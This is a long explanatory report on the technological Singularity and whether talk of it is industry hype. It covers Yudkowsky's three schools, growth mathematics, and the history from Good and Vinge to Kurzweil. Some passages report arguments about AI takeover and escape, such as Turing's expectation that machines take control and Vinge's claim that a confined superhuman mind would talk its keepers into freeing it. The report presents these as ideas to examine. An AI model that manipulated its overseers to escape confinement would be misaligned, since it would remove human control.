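# The technological Singularity and its relation to technology-industry hype

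## What the Singularity claim says and what is meant by hype

The technological Singularity is the claimed point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s. In July 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast that "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). News outlets interpreted the remark differently. ABC News took it to mean that AI can now improve itself. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) described a point past which people can no longer reliably predict or control progress. Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, noted that Altman's version differs from the sudden, uncontrolled break of science fiction.

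Many critics see such statements as a grander version of the marketing that technology companies have always produced. Their charge mixes three questions: whether talk of the Singularity sounds like hype, whether it serves the same purposes as hype, and whether its claims are true. Answering any of them requires some agreement on what "Singularity" and "hype" mean.

### Three versions of the claim

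In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, sorted Singularity talk into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

Accelerating change is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim adds that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict the date artificial intelligence will arrive.

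Yudkowsky named another school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, and credited it to the novelist Vernor Vinge. On this view, people have been the most intelligent minds on the planet throughout human history, so once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong form of the view, that future is wholly unpredictable, because only a mind as intelligent as the new one could foresee what it would do. Similarly, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to predict its next move.

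The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who expected runaway growth in machine intelligence once machines could design better machines. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that produces intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong version of the claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

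As Yudkowsky noted, the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts Vinge, who thinks nobody can see beyond that arrival, and Good, whose machines would outpace the old trend.

Each version could also be true while the others are false. Suppose that computing power doubles every two years for another century, but no machine ever does better research than people do. The accelerating change version would then be true, but people could still forecast the future, and there would be no feedback loop of machines designing better machines.

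The event horizon does not require accelerating progress. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) sketches a case in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly from a very low start and eventually passes the human level. If improving itself then proves too difficult for the machine, people face a mind they cannot predict, but there is no intelligence explosion.

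One good idea in a field where little was happening could start an intelligence explosion, even after decades of stagnation. The explosion could also end at a point people had foreseen, such as a limit on computation that engineers had already worked out. Similarly, people who could not predict Deep Blue's moves could still predict that it would beat an amateur.

Some people hold such partial positions. The forum post *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* judged Yudkowsky's schools in hindsight. It accepted accelerating change and the event horizon but called the intelligence explosion "interestingly wrong".

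Sandberg counted nine meanings of the term, though he thought most fell into the same three groups. One of the nine, nearly the reverse of the usual meaning, is the moment when growth stops accelerating and starts to level off. Because the term has so many meanings, a speaker who doesn't specify one can promote the strongest and switch to the mildest when someone objects.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

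In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a finite value. Exponential growth has no singularity, because its doubling time is constant and it stays finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

The table compares two quantities that start at 1 and double in the first two years. The hyperbolic case comes from a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of AI, retold in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). If machines did the research that makes computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would double the speed of the researchers and halve the time to the next doubling.

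| Doublings completed | Level reached | Years elapsed, exponential | Years elapsed, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 3.875 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 3.999996 |

The last column never passes 4 because the waits of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to exactly four years. Infinitely many doublings fit within those four years, and the twentieth ends about two minutes before they are up. In the exponential column, every doubling takes another two years, so the quantity is finite on any date.

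Sandberg gives the general rule as X′ = gX^φ. X is the level of knowledge or technology, X′ is how fast it grows, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly past progress feeds new progress. Under this rule, each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. With φ = 1 the factor is 1, and growth is exponential. With φ = 2 the factor is one half, as in Solomonoff's example. With φ = ½ the factor is about 1.4, and growth is slower than exponential. Any φ above 1 produces a singularity at a finite date.

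A shrinking doubling time is not enough by itself to produce a singularity. If the doubling times are two years divided by one, two, three, four and so on (two years, one year, eight months, six months), their sum grows without limit. Growth on that schedule eventually overtakes every exponential, but it does not reach infinity on any date. Ord adds a physical condition based on the time an AI system needs to design, build and test its successor, which he calls the generation time. Unless the generation time falls towards zero, no singularity can occur, however large the gain in each generation. A step that always takes a month would therefore rule one out.

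In one historical case, Heinz von Foerster fitted a hyperbola to human population growth and found that it reached infinity in 2026, according to the blog essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was*. He set the date at Friday 13 November, mostly as a joke. The formula had to fail before then, because the time between human generations can't be shortened much. It failed early: falling fertility had already begun to break the trend by the time of the blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011).

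Hardly anyone who uses a hyperbolic formula for technology expects a real infinity. They expect the curve to fit until some factor the formula leaves out takes over. Sandberg complains that people confuse the technological Singularity with the mathematical kind and then dismiss it as unphysical. That dismissal is mistaken, because none of Yudkowsky's three versions requires anything to become infinite.

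No date on an exponential curve is special, because any stretch of the curve looks like any other once the axis is rescaled. A writer who places a Singularity on one must get the date from something else, usually an estimate of the level at which machines match people.

### Hype as a promise that attracts resources

In ordinary speech, calling a forecast hype means calling it false, but sociologists who study technological promises use the word more carefully. Their field, the sociology of expectations, examines how statements about the future change what people do now. Nerlich (2017) explains that people who portray a future in a certain way prompt others to act, for instance by investing, and that those actions bring the future into the present. According to Brown and Michael's *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), promises matter most when a product has yet to prove useful and its makers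 need investment to continue. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) found that people turn promises into requirements that engineers have to meet.

Hype consists of promises about a technology that run ahead of the evidence and attract money, talent or attention. Promoters compete for the same allies and money, and Brown (2003) concluded in *Hope Against Hype* that they will "almost necessarily" exaggerate their promises to win them. This definition does not require dishonesty, because a sincere enthusiast can also overpromise and attract money. By contrast, Tech Policy Press's *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* treats hype as something that companies and their chief executives always craft on purpose.

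A promise can therefore be hype and still come true. Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, compares this with the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that collapses because people believe it will. Technologies often improve through use, because makers learn, costs fall with volume, and related products develop around them. Joly's example of a promise presented as a fact is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Calling it a law suggests that the future it describes is inevitable, and companies that believe this will spend what it takes to keep the pace.

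Belief in a technology can attract funding, but it can't make the technology work. During the 1990s, British researchers and companies promised animal organs for human patients, and a member of the regulatory body told Brown and a colleague that the technology had seemed "just around the corner". Because of such hopes, the authorities permitted severe experiments on primates, and the drug company Novartis funded a British firm, Imutran. The animal results stayed poor, and Novartis abruptly withdrew its money. Promises about AI can similarly raise money for chips, data centres and researchers, but they don't determine how hard the next improvement will be to find.

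People often describe the Singularity through what may be called a techno-transcendent narrative, in which technology soon frees people from basic limits such as death, scarcity and the human intellect. The narrative has four parts: a break with all earlier history is near, people will then escape the limits they have always had, nothing can stop this break, and a small group sees it coming while everyone else carries on as before.

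Dale Carrico, a long-standing critic of such stories, argued in *A Superlative Schema* (2007) that they give humanity the attributes theologians once gave to God. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how hype makes people feel they have little time to act before the chance is gone, and how charismatic leaders often spread it.

The narrative is separate from the three versions of the Singularity, and it fits poorly with the event horizon version, on which the future beyond superhuman intelligence is unpredictable. Anyone who accepts that version cannot consistently promise that this future will include immortality.

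### The repackaging claim

The charge that Singularity talk is familiar technology marketing in grander words, here the repackaging claim, contains three separate claims.

One claim, which anyone can check by reading the texts, is that Singularity talk has the same form as earlier promises, including the start-up world's talk of "disruption". Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, likens it to the promises long made for fusion energy, with utopia always "one round of investment away". Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares essays from late 2024 by Altman and by Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and finds the same rhetorical strategy in both despite real differences in execution.

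Hype can also mean talk that serves as marketing by raising money, drawing recruits and keeping attention on the speaker's company. The evidence for this is who listened and what they did next; a motive alone is weaker evidence. By the time Altman spoke, OpenAI had indicated that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. That gave him a reason to say something impressive, but it doesn't show that he spoke for that reason.

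The remaining claim, that Singularity talk therefore carries no evidential weight and a sensible listener may ignore it, does not follow from shared form and function. Those are facts about speeches and audiences, whereas the Singularity, in any version, is a claim about machines. A company that really had a system able to improve itself would also speak of an imminent and enormous change and use it to raise money, so its sales pitch would sound much like that of a company without one.

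That similarity does bear on how much weight to give testimony. Joly quotes a list by Steven Shapin, a historian of science, of what makes a claim credible, including whether listeners can attribute bias to the speaker and what risk the speaker takes by making the claim. Probability theory explains why these matter. A statement should raise a listener's confidence only to the extent that the speaker was more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. If a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and an executive would assert it with 90% probability if it were true and 80% if it were false, hearing the executive assert it should raise the listener's estimate to about 11%. If the speaker instead stood to lose heavily by being wrong, and would have asserted a false claim only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 50%.

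So an interested speaker's word changes the listener's estimate of the probability very little, and it gives no reason to lower it. Measurements can be judged separately from the speaker's word. If a company publishes a test that outsiders can repeat, the result is evidence for whatever the test shows, though somewhat weaker evidence if the company left other tests unpublished.

The Singularity claim's resemblance in form to earlier technology promises still gives critics an argument based on how those promises turned out. Brown observed that early hopes for new technologies are seldom in proportion to what follows. If promises of this form have usually failed, a listener has grounds to start from a low probability. But good direct evidence about the present case outweighs the record of past ones.

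### Four questions for any Singularity claim

Four questions help to show whether evidence could bear on a claim: what is measured, by what date, by what mechanism, and what the speaker would lose if wrong. These questions are this report's own and do not come from the sources above.

Accelerating change is the easiest version to measure and date, because its advocates work from curves. The intelligence explosion has a definite mechanism but usually no date. The event horizon in its strong form offers little to measure, because it holds that nobody can say what comes afterwards. Advocates of any version may or may not have something to lose if they are wrong. Listeners learn more from an executive who stakes money or a job on a forecast than from one who will be just as rich if it fails.

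Von Foerster's formula illustrates the four questions. He measured world population and named a date in 2026. The usual mechanism for such a curve is that more people produce more technology, which in turn supports more people. He was half joking, so he risked nothing. Because the measure and the date were definite, demographers could see long before 2026 that the formula had failed. On the podcast, Altman gave a date, the present, but left the other three questions unanswered.

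## From Turing and Good to Vinge, 1951 to 2000

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, warned in 1951 on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester that machines might overtake people. Turing (1951) said in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings from the same year: even if people kept the machines subservient by cutting the power "at strategic moments", they ought to feel "greatly humbled" as a species. In these passages the machines overtake people by learning and outliving them, without the feedback loop of machines designing their own successors.

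The word "singularity" came from the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to him, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every possible value instead of climbing steadily towards infinity, so the term suits an unpredictable future better than a merely fast one. But Ulam was paraphrasing, and nobody can tell from one sentence whether von Neumann meant the technical sense. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted the passage and judged that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, not of superhuman minds.

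### Good's argument, premise by premise

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea that machines could design better machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

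The better-known version fills one paragraph of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper mostly about memory, meaning and the brain. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
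4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The inference that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one is fairly sound. If the first such machine was the best that people could design, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

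The explosion does not follow, because Good did not specify how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to build. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the next 110, the next 115 and the next 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Each machine can design a better one forever without any of them reaching 120. Or suppose each machine adds a full ten points but takes twice as long to build as the one before. If the first successor takes a year, the tenth takes 512 years. Good also needed the premise that each gain in a machine's ability to design outweighs the greater difficulty of the next improvement. He did not state this premise, and wrote instead that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

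B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine with the intelligence of a man would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. I. J. Good agreed that such a machine would be poor value, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no evidence. Shortly afterwards he cited an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and joked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. If they are not, adding neurons, at least, does not raise intelligence at anything like the rate he supposed.

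Good dealt more carefully with an objection from science fiction, that a machine might refuse to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it.

Good's proviso about docility affects whether people benefit from an intelligence explosion, but a disobedient machine could set one off just as well. The proviso is also slightly circular, since people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself and would have to trust it before they could check it. Vinge later complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. In Vinge's view, such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

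As Gizmodo has pointed out, writers who quote the argument usually omit the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good did little to defend this claim. He expected the machine to give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and thought it might solve the problems created by "microbes and men" as well as those it created itself. He also acknowledged that the human race might become redundant.

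Good still put a price on the machine. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100,000 million to the world, so Good suggested, half in fun, that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, to build it. At those figures, the project would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Almost any research programme would pass such a test if its promoters could name a large enough payoff. The calculation also works only if the machine's value is positive, and Good had already admitted that although the value would be huge, "the sign is uncertain". If it might be negative, the possible loss is not limited to the cost of building the machine.

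Good concluded that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, but his guesses about the design were more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement, somewhat as a child does, and would be highly skilled with language. He also thought that its artificial neurons might communicate by miniature radio, which has not proved necessary.

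### Solomonoff's milestones and Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the term in a column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. According to the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*, he argued that once people create intelligences greater than their own, a technological and social transition will follow. He likened this transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole.

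Two years later, Ray Solomonoff published the first mathematical version from inside the field. He had spent the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) forecast a general theory of problem solving between 1986 and 2035, and machines able to improve themselves between 1991 and 2045. He placed the "infinity point", the date on which his formula reaches infinity, after these milestones. His forecasts left the start of the process uncertain by half a century, but implied that it would take only a few years once it began.

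That short timescale depends on idealised research. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that keeping computer speeds doubling has taken more and more labour and capital, and that factories need time to produce each new generation of chips.

Vinge's 1993 paper, written for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, became the standard statement of the Singularity idea. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counted as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain. Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, but he also noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so they are not independent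 chances.

Vinge expected the event within thirty years. His friend Charles Platt had told him that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

The window depends on a guess about how far the computers of the day fell short of the brain. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, some participants put the largest machines within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most thought hardware would match it in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people supposed, which could leave machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes about 20 years to close and a factor of ten billion about 66. The pessimistic estimate would therefore have put hardware parity near 2058,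 well outside the window, not counting any extra time needed for the software.

Vinge argued for rapid progress afterwards by analogy with evolution. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test ideas in their heads, while natural selection depends on animals living or dying. In his view, minds that ran such simulations much faster would outpace people as people had outpaced other animals. He then saw "no reason" why this progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. Good had also left this step unsupported, and the absence of known obstacles is weak evidence when nobody has yet tried it.

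Vinge chose the word "singularity" because people would have to discard their models of the world, not because any quantity would become infinite. The "exponential runaway" he described stays finite at every date. He expected the models to fail for two reasons. First, the new minds would think better as well as faster. He called a human-like mind running a million times faster only "weakly" superhuman, and he doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a person as a person differs from a dog. Second, the new minds might copy themselves, merge, and grow or shrink to fit a problem. Human ideas of the self, and of good and evil, depend on minds being separate and lasting, and exchanging only a little information through speech. Even clever forecasters who reasoned with those ideas would be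 using the wrong categories.

He argued that nobody could prevent any of this. Even if every government feared the result, each advance in automation would bring such economic, military and artistic advantages that a ban would merely ensure that someone else got them first. He thought confinement would also fail, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, so competition would favour the dangerous models.

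The competition argument explains why a rival would be tempted to break a ban, but whether the ban would fail depends largely on how easily others could detect a project and how much equipment it would need. Vinge discussed neither. His argument also applies only if the Singularity "can happen", so it does not show whether it can. He did think people would have some influence over how it happened, and compared them to someone who cannot stop an avalanche but can choose where to start it.

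Unusually for a forecaster, Vinge also described what would happen if the Singularity never came. If the brain was far more powerful than most people thought, or if nobody could automate the growing complexity of design, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s. There would be some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see the period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress. If the Singularity was approaching, he expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. Some of these signs are vague, but a reader could check at least the one about hardware.

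### Yudkowsky's four years

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Staring Into the Singularity*, an essay that used simple arithmetic to describe runaway progress. It assumes that computer speeds double every two years while human researchers do the work. Once computers as capable as people take over the research, each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The doublings take 24 months, 12, 6 and so on, for a total of 48 months.

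This is Solomonoff's series again, with the unstated assumption that each doubling takes as much work as the one before. If each doubling instead needs k times the work of the last, and the researchers are twice as fast, it takes k/2 times as long.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Months for the first four doublings | Months for all later doublings to finish |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 24, 12, 6, 3 | 48 in total |
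| 1.5 times | 24, 18, 13.5, 10.1 | 96 in total |
| 1.9 times | 24, 22.8, 21.7, 20.6 | 480 in total |
| 2 times | 24, 24, 24, 24 | They never finish |
| 3 times | 24, 36, 54, 81 | They never finish |

If the work doubles each time, machine researchers only keep the old pace. If it triples, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster. The original series gives no way to tell which row describes the real world, and later models of self-improvement differ mainly on this point.

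Two years after the essay appeared, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated it on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would take humanity beyond its biological limits. The economist Robin Hanson called the series the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen, but argued that history did not support it. If the pace of computing depended on humanity's total brainpower, doubling times should have fallen as the population grew. The population had tripled since 1930, but doubling times had not fallen to match. If the pace depended on the number of hardware designers, the profession's growth over half a century should have shortened the doubling time in proportion. As far as he could tell, it had not, though he had no figures and asked whether anyone did. He also doubted that twice as many researchers next year would halve the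 time to the next doubling.

If Hanson was right about the history, each doubling had been getting harder, and the top row of the table is the wrong one. His evidence is not quite decisive, because adding people differs from speeding them up. A thousand extra engineers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, which one engineer thinking a thousand times faster would avoid. The machines in Yudkowsky's series get faster, so they might avoid part of those losses, but they would still run out of easy improvements.

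Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the numbers to illustrate positive feedback, and agreed that nothing justified continuing the doubling time indefinitely. He called the scenario pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in the quality of thought. His own forecast was bolder than those numbers, and the evidence he offered for it was confidence in his own ability. He thought that, given computing power equal to a human brain's and the help of "a Manhattan Project", he could build a machine with transhuman scientific ability within five years, and that a Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

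Another contributor, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that the feedback loop already existed, since engineers use today's chips to design and simulate the next generation, which then helps with the one after that. He agreed that automating the rest of the work was the obvious next step, but saw no reason why it should make progress explosive when the existing loop had produced only exponential growth. The Extropians did not settle the matter. A defender of the explosion would have to explain why full automation differs in kind from extensive partial automation. One possible explanation is that the human share of the work currently sets the pace, so faster machines sit idle until people finish their part.

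### What Vinge would defend

Hanson had meant the 1998 debate to be about Vinge. He complained that many people expected a big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so he proposed that everyone examine Vinge's claim. Vinge took part by email and reduced his position to two points. He said that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for some time longer, and that its existence would bring forms of progress that people could understand less well than past advances.

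Hanson gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Vinge also held dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast change would then be, but he did not treat them as part of the concept and would not elaborate on or defend them. So in 1998, with no company involved, the claim that drew people in already differed from the one Vinge would defend.

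Vinge, the man most closely identified with the Singularity, was open about his doubts. He ranked the possible outcomes by how he would bet on them that week, though he called the exercise foolish. He ranked a very sudden takeoff among networks of small distributed machines first. His second likeliest outcome was no Singularity at all, because people would never get beyond the software engineering methods of the time and would fail to manage complexity. The gradual enhancement of human intelligence by computers and a gentle merging of people and machines tied for third.

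Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, questioned the claim that nobody can predict what lies beyond the Singularity. Its supporters often said that people would understand posthumans as little as insects understand people. Finney replied that insects can get by without that understanding. A butterfly that avoids large animals has a model of the world that also covers people, and lice and cockroaches have thrived beside humans. People might likewise predict some simple facts about superhuman minds, such as those that follow from competition and selection. This weakens the strong form of Vinge's view, that the future is wholly unpredictable, but not the two points Vinge was prepared to defend.

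Members of the list also argued over speed. Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) compared doubling times: about 70 years for population over the past few centuries, 35 for consumption per person, 15 for scientific progress, and two for computing power over the past half-century. Finney suggested on the list that once computers had more total thinking power than human brains, problem-solving ability might grow as fast as computing power. Hanson answered that even this would give a doubling only every two years or so, and he was not sure that was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind. It would still be extraordinary growth for an economy, which would expand about thirtyfold in a decade.

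In February 1999 the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to settle the mathematics on a single web page, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999). He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = exp(W). If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, then dW/dt = 1 and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law, with a constant doubling time. If computers do all the work instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V. Then dV/dt = V², and the solution is V = −1/t, with t counting up to zero.

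Speed is then one divided by the time remaining. It is 0.1 with ten units of time left, 1 with one unit left, and 100 with a hundredth of a unit left. In terms of Sandberg's general rule, replacing people with computers raises φ from 1 to 2. Moravec (2003) revised the equations in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* and showed that an exponent closer to 1 only postpones the singularity. An exponent of 2 puts it at time 1, and an exponent of 1.1 puts it at time 10.

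Moravec's conclusion depends on the assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to computer speed. Yudkowsky's argument relies on the same premise without stating it. Finney objected in the mailing-list thread *Re: Hans Moravec* that diminishing returns would set in, and that a growing number of computers and people would lose effort to coordination. Another contributor replied that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

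Moravec had meanwhile revised his dates. Finney (1999) recalled that in 1988 Moravec had expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. In 1999 he expected machines to reach human levels of intelligence by 2040.

### Big promises without a product

Singularity talk is hard to explain as just technology marketing, because its founders had little financial stake in selling technology. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* places Good in research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when the paper came out. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001*, but he was not selling computers. Vinge taught mathematics in San Diego and wrote novels. His reputation as the man who named the Singularity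 may have helped sell them, but that was a small stake compared with a share in a computer company.

Vinge's 1993 paper has the same form as the techno-transcendent narrative, with all four of its parts. Vinge claimed that a change comparable to the rise of human life was close, that immortality would be achievable if all went well, that nobody could stop the process, and that "very few" people had seen it coming in the 1950s. Vinge had nothing to sell, so finding this form in a company's later announcement shows little about the company's motives. He also included points that a promoter would leave out. He thought that human extinction was possible, and that a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop. He wrote that he sometimes wished he were watching from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

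Good knew that promises play a part in research. He predicted that by about 1980, impressive results from people and machines working closely together would encourage "large grants". He also predicted that nobody would start designing the ultraintelligent machine until "many people have talked big, and others have built small".

People were already making big claims about computers. In October 1964 the business magazine *Fortune* published Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), which called the computer the first invention to show something of what people call intelligence. The next year Herbert Simon, whose AI research at the Carnegie Institute of Technology drew on military money, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. By 1985 they still could not. Simon's forecast was hype in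 the sense used here, whether or not it won any particular grant. It promised more than the evidence supported, and Simon, unlike Good, belonged to a field that relied on such promises to persuade funders.

Critics responded immediately. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military. He found that game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had all seen early success on simple cases, followed by unexpected difficulty. He argued that researchers, like the alchemists, mistook early success for evidence that progress would continue. He was right about the pace of progress, but he was scornful of chess programs and lost to one in 1967.

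In 1973, the British applied mathematician James Lighthill reported on AI research to the Science Research Council, a public funder. He concluded that no part of the field had made the major impact researchers had promised, and he blamed what he called the combinatorial explosion. As a problem grows, the number of possibilities to search multiplies so quickly that a method that works on a toy example is useless at full size. Britain then cut most of its support for AI research. The same difficulty bears on Good's argument, since the search a designer faces may grow faster than the designer's ability. However, Lighthill was judging the programs of his day, and other methods may not have the same limits.

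Simon and Good each predicted human-level or superhuman machines within a few decades, and both dates passed without them. Only Simon's laboratory depended on persuading funders. Self-interest may have encouraged his optimism, but it cannot fully explain an error that Good also made. Exposing a motive also would not have helped a reader in 1965 find the weak point in Good's paper, which was the missing premise about returns.

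Yudkowsky helped to set up a research group of his own in 2000, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which ran on donations. It now goes by the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

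## Kurzweil's accelerating returns, 1999 to 2024

Good and Vinge argued for the Singularity with very little data. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for machines that read print aloud and recognise speech, used charts to argue for it. He published a large set of forecasts with dates in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), explained the theory behind them in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and expanded the theory in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

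Kurzweil opens the 2001 essay by promising readers that they "will get $40 trillion just by reading" and understanding it. He adds that authors will do just about anything to keep a reader's attention. The promise is sales patter, but the argument that follows has definite premises, some of which readers can check.

### A law of acceleration

Kurzweil argues that evolution speeds up because each stage produces more capable methods, which the next stage then uses. On his timeline, the first steps of life took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. He treats technology as a continuation of the same process. He estimates that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000.

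Nobody has a unit for progress in general, so that figure is hard to test. Computing is easier to measure, and Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001.

The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. Each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off near its limits. Engineers then move to another, which in Kurzweil's view keeps the overall trend exponential. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

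He also gave the feedback a simple mathematical form. Let V be the computing speed a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed because engineers design new machines with the help of existing ones. Then dW/dt = kW, where k is a constant, and both quantities grow exponentially. To explain why the doubling time had shrunk, Kurzweil added N, the amount spent on computing, which also grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = kNW, and the growth rate itself rises exponentially. This "double exponential" outruns every ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date. (The essay's algebra contains a slip: the exponent in its printed solution grows only as the square of time. The formula Kurzweil fitted to the historical data does have the double exponential form.)

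Moravec's equations used the same two variables but reached infinity because they assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed. Kurzweil agreed that innovations generally multiply one another's effects, and called his own assumption conservative. Whether the curve has a mathematical singularity therefore depends on how knowledge affects speed, which neither man measured.

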